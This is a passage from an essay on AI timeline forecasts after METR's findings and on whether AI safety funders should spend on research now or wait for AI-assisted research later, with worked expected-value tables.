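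Other evidence suggests slower progress. In an earlier METR test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models each had a budget of up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model. The two best achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1%. Newer models have since replaced all six. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses later data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, which could be further ahead.

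Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's findings. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had barely changed their forecast dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Then, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

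Everyone who wrote the November update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Most of their several methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's redacted report influenced their forecasts more than anything else. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than half.

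### One year now or ten later

Suppose a funder can pay for one researcher-year of safety work now, or save the money and get ten AI-assisted researcher-years in 2028. The table compares the two options for a funder who expects advanced AI soon and one who expects it later. The chances that the work is ready in time are invented, and the figure below each chance is that chance multiplied by the value of the work.

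| | Expects AI soon | Expects AI later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that work done now is in time | 50% | 95% |
| Chance that work done in 2028 is in time | 20% | 80% |
| One researcher-year now | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ten later, if each adds as much as the first | 2 | 8 |
| Ten later, with Cook's diminishing returns | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Ten later, if half of that is also unreliable | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If AI assistance produced ten times as much good research and returns didn't diminish, both funders should wait to spend. But with diminishing returns, ten years' work done at once is worth only about twice as much as one year's, so the funder who expects AI soon should spend now. If people also can't trust half of the results, both funders should spend now.

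Nearsightedness favours waiting, because some of today's research may turn out to be irrelevant. If half of it did, the value of working now would fall to 0.25 for the first funder and about 0.48 for the second. With diminishing returns but reliable results, both funders should then wait. The decision therefore depends as much on the quality of AI research as on the arrival date.

Work done now can also improve later work. Suppose AI will eventually add 1,000 researcher-years of safety work, and one year spent now on methods for checking that work makes an extra 1% of it reliable, a gain of ten researcher-years. If that gain has only a 20% chance of coming in time, its expected value is 2 researcher-years, compared with 0.5 for ordinary research now. Better checking would still be worth more unless diminishing returns removed at least three quarters of its value.

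### What earlier dates change

If advanced AI may arrive in 2027 or 2028, enhancing human minds can't help unless something delays AI for decades. A different kind of AI system is also unlikely to be ready in time, though LawZero's proposed guardrail might be. Most of the benefit from work on aligning present systems would come from methods that developers can use immediately. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques.

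If advanced AI arrives early, slowing development becomes more valuable because every other route needs the time. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. However, early arrival leaves less time to negotiate an agreement. Funders who want a slowdown soon may have to concentrate on the few companies and officials who could act within months.

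People who expect advanced AI later still have reason to keep some slow projects going. Forethought thinks a strong AI safety community in China would be more valuable if AI arrives later, partly because it would take a long time to build. A community that needs ten years to develop won't be ready in 2035 if funders wait until 2030 to start supporting it.

Some people nevertheless argue that everyone should plan for advanced AI to arrive early, because their work would then have a larger effect on the outcome. Fewer people would have had time to contribute, and the important companies and kinds of system are already known. Forethought disputes that these reasons make the effect of work larger overall in early scenarios.

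Cook and Corlouer's curve gives a way to test the argument. On it, a little extra preparation raises the chance of success, Q, in proportion to Q(1 − Q), so it helps most when success and failure are about equally likely. The table uses invented values of Q and assumes that the same work adds equally to preparedness in both cases.

| Chance of success if AI arrives early | Chance if it arrives late | Where extra preparation helps more |
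|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | Early, by 2.8 times |
| 10% | 90% | Equal |
| 10% | 40% | Late, by 2.7 times |

The claim holds in the first row, where late arrival would probably go well anyway, but fails in the last row, where early arrival is close to hopeless and more time would make success a real possibility. The funder also has to weight each scenario by its probability. If late arrival were three times as likely as early arrival, preparing for late arrival would do more good in all three rows.

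A funder can prepare first for the early arrival of advanced AI and switch to other work if it doesn't happen, but can't prepare for an early arrival after the fact. Researchers who work on urgent problems also gain skills they can use later. These are good reasons to do the urgent work first when the arguments for urgent and later work are about equally strong, but they don't justify delaying projects that need an early start.

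Forecasts can also change faster than people can change jobs. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A funder that redesigned its whole budget after that update would have had to redesign it again in November. Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than there would be if advanced AI arrived in 2027, or if it has no fallback for a later arrival.

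In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive matters even more for the field's combined portfolio than for any one person's choices. A funder can support one researcher who spends 2027 on safeguards for existing models and another who starts a ten-year project, so neither researcher needs to hedge individually.
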